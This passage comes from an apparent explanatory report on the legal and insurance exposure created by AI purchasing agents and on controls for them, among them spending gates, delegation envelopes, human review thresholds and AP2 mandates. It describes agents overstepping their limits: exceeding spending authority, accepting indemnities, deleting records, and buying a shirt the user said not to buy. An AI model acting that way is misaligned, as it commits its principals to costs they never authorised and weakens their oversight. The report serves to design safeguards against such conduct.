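The definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", so it includes a purchasing agent built on a language model. But an unwanted order for jars causes no injury or damage, so general liability insurance wouldn't have paid for it even before 2026. The exclusions would matter if, say, the agent ordered the wrong cleaning chemical and a customer got hurt. If that injury fell under the products policy, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) would remove cover for any bodily injury "arising out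 of" generative AI.

Nobody knows how many insurers use these exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusions, didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. The co-founder of Testudo, who would benefit from wide adoption because his start-up sells AI cover, had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately.

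A broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley could matter more. It applies to policies for directors and officers, professional errors, and fiduciary duties, and removes cover for any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". If an agent's contracts seriously damaged a company and its shareholders sued the directors for poor oversight, an ordinary directors' policy might pay for their defence, but one with Berkley's exclusion probably wouldn't. London insurers are considering similar wording. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to a Lloyd's Market Association forum in April, covered an absolute AI exclusion and the questions insurers should ask about AI when a business applies for cover.

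Cyber insurance has a different gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* argues that cyber policies are written with an intruder in mind, so they may not apply when a company's own agent deletes records using valid credentials. The same reasoning would exclude a purchase that an agent made with the company's own card. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, a guide for the insurer's customers, expects AI to change losses under existing cyber, crime, directors' and liability policies, partly because software can repeat an error across many transactions before anyone responds.

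| Cover | What it mainly pays for | Would it pay for the jars? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General liability | Injury, property damage, libel and similar claims | No, with or without an AI exclusion |
| Cyber | Losses from intrusions and data breaches | Unlikely if the agent used valid credentials |
| Crime | Theft and fraud | Unlikely if nobody stole or lied |
| Directors and officers | Claims against managers personally | No, but it might pay for a later lawsuit against them |
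| Dedicated AI liability | Claims by others whom the AI harmed | Probably not |

Dedicated AI cover comes closest. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025) describes a policy from several Lloyd's insurers that pays damages and legal fees if a customer or other third party sues because an AI tool underperformed. A later list of the policy's benefits, in FF News, includes claims over incorrect decisions and improper tool use. The jar order looks much like those errors, except that it harmed the food company itself rather than a third party. If the company refused to pay and the jar maker sued, it would be suing for breach of contract, and the insurer could argue that it hadn't agreed to cover that kind of harm. Testudo's cover is also for third parties' financial losses.

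*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that insurers already carry a good deal of risk from AI agents without having priced it, because older policies neither mention nor exclude it. Some companies may therefore have cover that their insurers did not intend to sell. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that no leading case yet shows how courts will read the new AI exclusions. Most AI lawsuits so far have been about issues such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, so it may be some time before a court considers an unwanted purchase by an AI agent.

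### When the buyer is a public body

A private company usually has to honour a contract if it made its agent appear to have authority, but the US federal government usually doesn't. The difference goes back at least to the nineteenth century, but its best-known statement is in the Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Insurance Corp v. Merrill* (1947).

In March 1945, Idaho wheat farmers applied to a government-owned insurer to cover 460 acres. They told its local committee that 400 of those acres were spring wheat, reseeded on land already used for winter wheat. The committee said the whole crop was insurable, and the insurer accepted their application. But a regulation published seven weeks before they applied had excluded reseeded wheat. Drought destroyed most of the crop in July, and the insurer refused to pay for the reseeded land.

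The court ruled for the insurer by five votes to four. It assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay. But it held that anyone who deals with the government "takes the risk of having accurately ascertained" that its representative has authority. This applies even if the representative doesn't know the limits of that authority.

That last point could reverse the result in Reid and colleagues' server example. If the buyer were a federal agency that had validly cut the AI agent's limit to $10,000, the seller would probably bear the risk that the agent was still using the old $20,000 limit.

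Robert Jackson, one of the dissenting judges, thought it absurd to expect farmers to know what was in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its regulations. He wrote that a farmer who read it all "would never get time to plant any crops". That objection is somewhat weaker now that a supplier's software could read the whole Register quickly. But an agent's spending limit would probably be in an agency's internal database, which the supplier can't read.

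English law protects suppliers to local councils much better. Under section 135 of the Local Government Act 1972, a supplier doesn't have to check whether a council has followed its own rules for making contracts, and breaking those rules doesn't invalidate the contract. A council whose agent ignored an internal spending limit would therefore have a weaker defence than a federal agency. But the section doesn't protect a supplier if the council had no legal power to make the contract. In *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham* (1991), the House of Lords held that councils had no power to make interest-rate swaps, a kind of financial bet, so the banks couldn't enforce them.

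Unlike a company, a federal agency can't ratify an unauthorised deal by accident. A senior contracting official has to approve the deal, and can do so only under certain conditions, including a fair price, a lawyer's support, and money that was available both when the representative made the deal and when the official approves it.

The rule currently has two versions. *Ratification of unauthorized commitments*, from the March 2026 edition of the procurement regulations, lets an official approve a deal if the government has received or will receive a benefit. *FAR Overhaul*, a shorter rewrite of the regulations, allows this only if the government has already accepted the goods or received a benefit. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 1* told its contracting officers to use the rewrite from 1 February 2026. Hogan Lovells'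 *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) reports that the government began the formal process of adopting it in June.

Under the new wording, a federal agency with a contract like the one for jars could probably approve payment for the three deliveries it had already accepted, but would find it harder to approve the 17 still to come.

If nobody ratifies the deal, the supplier may still be paid. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, the government can sometimes pay the reasonable value of what it received, even without a valid contract.

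The Antideficiency Act also puts officials themselves at risk. It forbids federal officers and employees from committing more money than Congress has made available, or committing money before Congress has made it available. The agency head must immediately report any violation to the President and Congress. The person responsible may face discipline, and criminal penalties if they acted knowingly and wilfully.

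The Act applies to commitments as well as payments. In federal budgeting, an obligation includes a legal duty that the other party's actions could turn into a debt. An unlimited indemnity therefore breaches the Act on the day an authorised official accepts it, even if no claim follows, because nobody can show that Congress has provided enough money to cover it.

The 2012 opinion applied this to two employees at the Department of Commerce. The one who downloaded the free photographs had no authority to make contracts. The other had a government purchase card and used it to subscribe to a video service whose terms also included an indemnity. The department paid the quarterly bills for two years.

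The Office declined to decide whether either employee had broken the law, but it concluded that in general, ticking the box violates the Act only if the person has authority, because someone without it can't create an obligation. The indemnity is unenforceable in both cases, but the authorised employee's agency still has to report the violation, and then renegotiate the terms or cancel the account. Procurement rules have since addressed these clauses. PocketLaw's *Unenforceability of unauthorized obligations* reproduces one such rule, which states that many suppliers' licence agreements contain indemnities that conflict with federal law.

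It is unclear what would happen if an agent ticked the box. The Act applies to an "officer or employee", and software is neither. If the agent is just a tool, the employee who connected it to a purchase card has accepted the indemnity and may have violated the Act without seeing the clause.

If the legal test is instead what authority the agent had, it probably had none. Under the rewritten regulations, only contracting officers may sign contracts, and agencies are to give authority for small purchases to individual employees and members of the armed forces. Like the employee who downloaded the photographs, the agent would then have made an unauthorised commitment without anyone violating the Act.

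No court ruling or published opinion seems to settle which of these readings is correct. The procurement rules also leave some simpler questions unanswered. As of October 2026, no federal acquisition rule governed how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

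## Limits and checks that act before a commitment is made

Unlike US federal agencies, which can sometimes disown an order that their agent had no authority to place, most organisations need to stop the order before it goes out. An instruction in the agent's prompt won't do that reliably, and a budget alert arrives after the spending. The measures below act earlier, though most slow purchases or lose some good ones.

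### A spending gate

A spending gate is ordinary software that controls an agent's purchases. The agent can propose an order, but only the gate has the card, the supplier logins and the right to issue purchase orders. It decides by fixed rules, without using a language model.

Suppose a marketing agent wants an email-sending service. The seller charges a $900 setup fee and $400 a month for at least 24 months, and raises the price by 5% in the second year. The department has $12,000 left in its budget.

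1. Proposal. The agent fills in a form with the price, fees, minimum term, price rises and renewal date, and attaches the seller's terms.
2. Full-term cost. The gate adds up what the company would owe if it left at the first opportunity: $900 + $4,800 + $5,040 = $10,740. If the agent had left the minimum term blank, the gate would have refused the order.
3. Reservation. In one indivisible step, the gate checks that $10,740 is available and sets it aside in a ledger. That leaves $1,260 for other agents to spend.
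4. Authority. The gate looks up the agent's current limits. That morning, the marketing director cut the most it may commit to in one contract from $15,000 to $10,000.
5. Decision. The gate refuses the order and returns the $10,740 to the budget.

If the order had passed, the gate would have placed it and reserved the money until the seller confirmed. The authority check comes late to keep the time between it and the order as short as possible.

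The agent proposes a monthly plan for the same service at $480, with no setup fee or minimum term. The full-term cost is now $480, so the gate approves the plan. Before each renewal, it reserves another $480, and it cancels the plan if the money or authority is no longer available. If the company uses the service for two years, it will pay $11,520, which is $780 more than under the contract the gate refused.

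The arithmetic takes milliseconds, so a gate costs almost nothing in speed. The main cost is in lost deals like this one.

Pay-as-you-go services have no contract term over which to total the cost, but a gate can reserve money for a fixed period. To run ten servers at $5 an hour each for a day, the agent would reserve $1,200, and fixed code would shut the servers down after 24 hours unless the agent had reserved more money. InfoQ also recommends using credentials that expire quickly and giving each agent its own cloud account, so that the company can ban large servers there without affecting anything else.

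### What the gate misses

The gate takes its figures from the form the agent fills in. If the agent mistakes the 24-month contract for a monthly plan, the gate reserves $1,300 and approves the order. A second model could fill in the form separately, and the gate could refuse any order where the two forms differ. But two copies of the same model may well misread the same clause.

Some obligations have no figure to put in the form. Suppose clause 14 of the email service's terms makes the customer cover all claims arising from its emails, without limit. The full-term cost on the form would still be $10,740. The gate could search for words such as "indemnify" and refer any match to a person, but it would miss a clause that read "you will make us whole". It would also refer a large share of orders, because many online terms contain an indemnity.

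In a stricter approach, a lawyer reads and approves the terms of the vendors the company uses most, and the gate compares the terms at checkout with the approved copy. It blocks the order if anything has changed, even if the vendor has only corrected a typo.

A gate also can't stop commitments that don't pass through it, such as the terms of a free service that an agent accepts in its browser. The company can restrict the agent to approved websites, but then the agent can't find a better supplier elsewhere.

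### Delegation envelopes

Money is only one of the things an agent can get wrong, so a company may want to describe more fully what the agent can do alone. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call the set of permitted actions a delegation envelope. An action falls inside the envelope only if it meets four conditions:

- Meaning. It matches what the person asked for.
- Evidence. It relies on sources that the organisation accepts and that are recent enough.
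- Procedure. The agent followed an approved method.
- Authority. The agent's role allows the action.

The agent acts on its own within its spending and contract limits and asks first when a commitment is at the edge of them. If a commitment would exceed the limits, the agent either refers the matter to someone or does nothing.

In one example, an agent has to rebook an employee's trip because a meeting has moved. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. It must use airline data less than 15 minutes old. It would ask about an increase close to the cap and refer an international trip to a person.

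The formal definition has only two categories, actions inside the envelope and actions outside it, so the organisation has to decide how wide to make the boundary between them. It might have the agent ask about any increase between 150 and 200. Asking does little harm here because the agent can first place a hold on the fare, which keeps the price while someone decides. For most purchases, a supplier's quotation that stays open for a week also holds the price.

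Software often can't be certain that all four conditions hold, because a language model has inferred some of them. Armesto and Kolb therefore also define an envelope in terms of probability. The agent may take an action if:

Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R)

R scores how serious an action is, and α is the confidence that action requires, which never falls as R rises. A repeat order of printer paper might need 80% confidence, and a three-year contract 99.9%.

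They also prove that checking each step on its own is not enough. For example, a clerk may be allowed to draft and approve payments, but not to approve a payment they drafted. An envelope therefore needs rules about whole sequences, including running totals. Such rules are also needed to stop eight permitted purchases from adding up to an unauthorised sum.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Its weak point is its reliance on a probability, because language models' stated confidence is often inaccurate. It suggests a useful test, which is to reword the rules without changing their meaning, for example from "no longer than twelve months" to "at most a year", and check whether the agent still treats the same actions as permitted. If it doesn't, a company should not rely on the envelope.

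### When human approval is worth its cost

A company can work out roughly which orders a person should check. Suppose a review costs $15 of somebody's time, 2% of orders are wrong, and the company can't recover 60% of a wrong order's value. Reviewing an order worth V then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.60 × V, or 1.2% of V. The review pays for itself when:

V > $15 ÷ 0.012 = $1,250

V has to be the commitment's value over its full term. For the support tool, a review saves an average of $648 if the company counts the full $54,000. If it counts only the first $1,500 payment, the average saving is $18, which barely covers the cost of the review.

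The threshold varies a lot between kinds of order. The percentages below are invented, but the differences between them are plausible.

| Order | Share that are wrong | Share of value unrecoverable | Review pays above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 2% | 60% | $1,250 |
| Repeat order of ordinary stock | 0.5% | 20% | $15,000 |
| Reserved cloud capacity | 2% | 100% | $750 |
| First order of made-to-measure goods | 5% | 80% | $375 |

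A single approval limit for everything is therefore wasteful. With a $1,250 limit, the company would needlessly review $10,000 orders of ordinary stock but let through $1,000 orders for odd-sized desks.

Waiting for approval can also lose a deal. If the delay costs the company an average of 0.3% of an order's value, a review saves 0.9% instead of 1.2%, and the threshold rises to about $1,670.

The same reasoning gives a formula for α, the confidence an agent needs before acting alone. The agent should skip the review only if the expected loss is below $15, so α = 1 − 15 ÷ (0.6 × V). That comes to 98% at $1,250, 99.5% at $5,000 and 99.95% at $54,000. At $54,000, the agent can be wrong on no more than about one order in 2,200. A company would need many thousands of past orders to know whether its agent was that reliable, and few companies sign that many large contracts. For large commitments,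 it makes more sense to have a person review each one.

### What reviewers miss

These calculations assume that the reviewer catches every wrong order. At $75 an hour, $15 pays for 12 minutes of review, so one person can review about 40 orders in an eight-hour day. If the agents refer 200 orders a day, that person has less than two and a half minutes for each order, which is too little time to read a contract.

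Even a reviewer with plenty of time will miss some errors, because errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found this effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), using a task that resembled airport baggage screening. People missed the target object 7% of the time when it appeared in half the images, but 30% of the time when it appeared in only 1% of them. If someone reviewing orders also missed 30% of the wrong ones, the $1,250 threshold would rise to about $1,790. Reading an order isn't much like searching an image, so the exact miss rate may not carry over.

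Hospitals provide evidence on what happens when people see too many warnings. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug-safety alerts on their prescribing systems. Many of those overrides were correct because the alert didn't matter for that patient, but doctors who dismiss irrelevant alerts all day can easily dismiss an important one. The review didn't involve AI agents, and a direct test with purchase orders would be more convincing.

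A company should therefore refer few orders to human reviewers, and check that the referrals are useful. Armesto and Kolb propose measuring the share of referrals in which the reviewer changed the outcome or confirmed that the order needed approval, and the seconds of human attention spent per authorised action. A company could also insert an occasional order that it knows is wrong to see how many its reviewers catch, as airports test screeners with fake images of weapons.

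The approval screen should also show the reviewer the minimum term and the full-term cost, which the gate has already calculated, instead of the agent's description of the purchase. A reviewer who sees only "Customer-support tool, $1,500, approve?" could easily approve it without knowing that the full-term cost is $54,000.

### Showing the limit to the seller

The controls described so far all operate inside the buyer's organisation. South and colleagues call such controls one-sided, because a company that blocks some of its agent's actions doesn't tell the service on the other side about the restriction. This matters legally because a seller who knows about a limit can't rely on the agent's apparent authority to exceed it.

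The simplest way to tell sellers about an agent's limits is a notice, which a company could send to its suppliers and include in its purchase orders and its agent's emails. It could say, "This software can order goods up to its approved limits. It can't accept a minimum term, an exclusivity clause or an indemnity. Only our procurement manager can." Disclosing these restrictions gives the seller little help in bargaining, unlike disclosing a price ceiling.

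A notice of the agent's limits works best with suppliers who read their email. An automated checkout page has nowhere to enter one, and the vendor's terms may state that whoever ticks the acceptance box has authority to accept them. The company also has to keep to the limits itself, because paying for contracts that exceed them would undermine the notice. Some sellers will respond to the notice by refusing to deal with the agent.

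A single-use card is a payment card number that the issuer closes after one charge. It usually has a maximum amount and often works with only one named seller. It protects well against duplicate charges and surprise renewals, but the seller sees only that the card worked, not the buyer's limit. If the agent used such a card for the support tool, the first $1,500 would go through and the second payment would fail, leaving the company behind on a contract with $52,500 left to pay. Subscription sellers may also reject these cards because they need a card they can charge repeatedly.

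### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

The most developed attempt to carry the buyer's limits to the other parties is the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, which Google launched in September 2025. It uses mandates, which are signed, machine-readable records of what a buyer has authorised an agent to purchase. PayPal describes the first version, which had Cart, Intent and Payment Mandates. Version 0.2, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two:

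- A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the seller checks it.
- A Payment Mandate covers how the agent may pay, and the payment companies check it.

Each can be open or closed. An open mandate contains limits for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, while a closed one covers one finished order. If the user is present, they approve the closed mandates directly. If not, the purchase goes like this:

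1. The agent drafts open mandates, such as "20 laptops from this dealer, up to $20,000".
2. A screen run by ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows them to the user, who approves and signs.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the seller returns a signed copy of the order.
4. The agent signs closed mandates tied to that exact order.
5. The company that provides the card details checks the order against the payment limits, and releases a payment token for that order only.
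6. The seller checks the order against the limits on items, takes the payment and issues a receipt.

Fixed code must perform all of these checks, even if the seller uses an agent to talk to customers. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that a seller who is unsure whether an order meets the user's conditions can require the user to come back and confirm it. This lets sellers query a strange order without losing the sale.

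Mandates should be very good at catching a wrong quantity. If an agent tried to order 200 laptops with a mandate for 20, the dealer's software would have to reject the order. Mandates would also help when a confirmation arrives late, because an agent is not allowed to present its open mandates again until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. But AP2's *Implementation Considerations* leaves the buyer's side to enforce that rule. It suggests having fixed code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it, and a spending gate would fit naturally at that step.

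These checks would not have caught the support contract. AP2's *Payment Mandate* limits the amount, the seller, the payment method, the dates, how often the agent may pay and the total budget. It does not limit the length of a contract, automatic renewal or an indemnity. Suppose the office manager had signed a mandate for monthly payments of up to $1,500 and a total of $6,000. The checks would have approved four payments and refused the fifth. The company would have spent the $6,000 it intended but would still owe $48,000 under the contract.

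AP2 lets anyone define new kinds of limit, so someone could add a limit on the total commitment. For it to work, the seller's signed order would have to state the minimum term in machine-readable form, and sellers who profit from long terms have little reason to do this.

A budget also applies only to payments under one mandate, so a manager who signs two mandates for the same project has approved two budgets. Dakota's payment software gives each payee a separate budget by default, which could cause a similar problem, so Dakota won't let a customer add a payee to a rule unless the rule also caps the combined amount or number of payments.

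The seller doesn't necessarily learn the budget. The Payment Mandate goes to the payment companies, and the agent may reveal only the limits that each party needs for its own check. This protects the buyer's bargaining position, but it makes it harder to argue later that the seller knew the agent had exceeded its budget.

Few sellers can use any of this yet. Mandates work within a wider standard for agent shopping, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), and only when both the seller and the agent's platform declare support for them. In September, Rijo reported in *Explaining UCP* (2026) that only 26 sites had adopted UCP. Ordinary card payments don't routinely carry information about what a buyer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, the technical body behind the EMV card specifications, has released a draft framework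 to change that.

### What a mandate proves

A mandate can show what the buyer approved and what the seller offered, but it doesn't settle who pays when they disagree about an order. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for Google's AP2 describes the aim as providing evidence that helps payment networks decide who is accountable, and the specification leaves dispute resolution out of scope.

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the cyber-security researcher Aashis Luitel gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task.

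AP2 would probably have prevented that purchase if the shop had required a mandate, because the user never signed one. A purchase with a mandate is a harder case. If the office manager signed a mandate for the support tool with no limit on the contract's length, the records would prove that the manager approved the vendor and the monthly payments, but not that the manager had the authority to commit the company to $54,000. In court, the signature would probably still help the vendor more than the company.

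US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. According to Fortune, it would generally require an agent with documented, revocable authority to keep real-time records of what it does for its user. It would also direct the standards agency NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that the user delegated that authority. But it wouldn't expressly require records that connect the user's instruction with the retailer's and payment service's records.

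### Agreeing who bears an unexpected order

Two companies can settle the question themselves before their agents start trading. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft terms for this purpose. Companies could put them in a long-term supply agreement, or an online marketplace could include them in its rules. The terms come from a project of the European Law Institute, a research body, and UNCITRAL. The version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that the institute has not approved.

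Like the Model Law, the draft binds whoever uses an automated system to what the system does. The parties can make an exception for an "unexpected outcome", using one of three definitions in the draft. The table applies each definition to the two laptop orders from earlier: one for 200 laptops instead of the usual 20, and one for the usual 20 after management had cut the budget to $5,000.

| An outcome is unexpected if it ... | 200 laptops instead of 20 | 20 laptops after the budget cut |
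| --- | --- | --- |
| falls outside the limits or purposes stated in the contract | Yes, if the contract sets a lower maximum | Only if the contract states the budget |
| was not reasonable for the parties to expect | Probably | No |
| departs from the limits the buyer set in its own system, as the contract allows | Yes, if the buyer had set a lower limit | Yes, if somebody had entered the $5,000 |

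The definition in the last row covers the order that looks entirely normal to the dealer, which the doctrine of mistake and Article 8 of the Model Law can't. A dealer is therefore unlikely to accept the definition without a discount or some way to see the buyer's settings. It also wouldn't help a company that had entered the wrong figure, or that had cut the budget without updating the software. Another term in the draft makes each party promise that its system's settings match the contract, so a careless buyer could even be in breach.

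The parties also choose what happens after an unexpected outcome:

- The buyer automatically escapes the order.
- The buyer can object promptly, and both sides then review the order and may agree to drop it.
- The buyer escapes but must promptly say so, and can instead choose to keep the order.
- The buyer escapes only if it gives prompt notice, and otherwise has to honour the order.

The right to choose favours the buyer. If a company's agent mistakenly orders 200 laptops, the company can keep them at the old price if the price rises by 15% the next day, or return them if it falls. The last option is fairer to the seller, who at least knows that the order stands if the buyer says nothing. The draft doesn't define "promptly", so the parties would be wise to specify a number of hours.

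The terms can also restrict which systems each side may use, by name or by technical specification. A list of names would need frequent updating, since companies change the models behind their agents every few months. The terms bind only the parties to them, so if the dealer has already ordered 180 extra laptops from a manufacturer, it still has to pay for them.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period goes further by letting the buyer cancel for any reason within a fixed time. Reid and colleagues suggested one for marketplaces after their server-hardware example. The European draft has no general cooling-off right, since its notice provisions apply only to unexpected outcomes, but two businesses can agree on one.

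Suppose the company that ordered 60 odd-sized desks for $30,000 had 24 hours to cancel for free. The seller's agent could no longer safely book a metalworker within a minute of receiving the order. Work on every order would start a day later, even though the great majority are never cancelled, and the seller might charge 1% more, or $300, to make up for this.

On the earlier figures, wrong orders cost the company an average of 1.2% of order value, so the 1% charge is worth paying only if somebody notices more than five in six of the wrong orders within the day. A $15 review before the order would be much cheaper. Cooling-off periods make more sense where an agent has to act while everyone is asleep, and they have to be long enough for someone to notice a wrong order and respond.

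Cancellation periods suit some purchases badly. A cloud customer could use $5,000 of computing overnight and cancel in the morning, and a buyer of anything with a volatile price could wait and cancel if the price fell.

### Who has to adopt each measure

Reid and colleagues divide deployments by how much governance the agents share. An organisation may control every agent, join others under agreed rules, or send its agent onto the open internet, where nobody is in charge. At each step, the organisation can apply fewer of the useful controls itself.

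| Measure | Who has to adopt it | Delay | Deals it may lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending gate | Buyer | Almost none | Good long-term contracts |
| Delegation envelope | Buyer | Time to write the rules | Useful purchases the rules didn't foresee |
| Human approval | Buyer | Minutes to days | Offers that expire |
| Notice of limits | Buyer, and sellers have to read it | None for permitted orders | Sellers who then avoid the agent |
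| Single-use card | Buyer and card issuer | Almost none | Sellers who need a reusable card |
| Mandates | Buyer's platform, seller and payment companies | One confirmation per task or order | Most sellers, for now |
| Terms on unexpected outcomes | Buyer and seller, or a marketplace | One negotiation | Sellers who won't carry the buyer's risk |
| Cooling-off period | Buyer and seller, or a marketplace | The length of the period | Urgent orders |

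A company whose agent buys from unfamiliar websites can rely on only the first three, and perhaps the card. The support contract was bought from such a website, and a gate with a field for the minimum term would have stopped the purchase.

### The market access rule

Regulators have made pre-purchase limits compulsory in at least one market. Some American stockbrokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without checking the orders first. In 2010 the SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to have controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would take the customer past a preset credit limit or the broker past a preset capital limit. The controls must also reject orders whose price or size looks like an error, and orders that seem to be duplicates.

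This is a spending gate with a running total and a check for repeats. The broker, not the customer, must have direct and exclusive control over it, so a trader in a hurry can't switch it off. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The controls slightly delay every order, which matters to traders who compete in microseconds but wouldn't matter to a company buying desks.

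The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's software malfunctioned. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected the limit to any system that could block an order. In 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

No comparable rule seems to require card issuers or cloud providers to enforce a business customer's spending limit before each purchase. The case for one is weaker than it was for brokers, because a runaway trading program can disrupt a whole market, whereas a company that rents too many servers mostly harms itself. Brokers also have their own reason to enforce limits, since they may have to cover a customer's trades if the customer can't pay, while a cloud provider usually earns more when a customer exceeds its limit.
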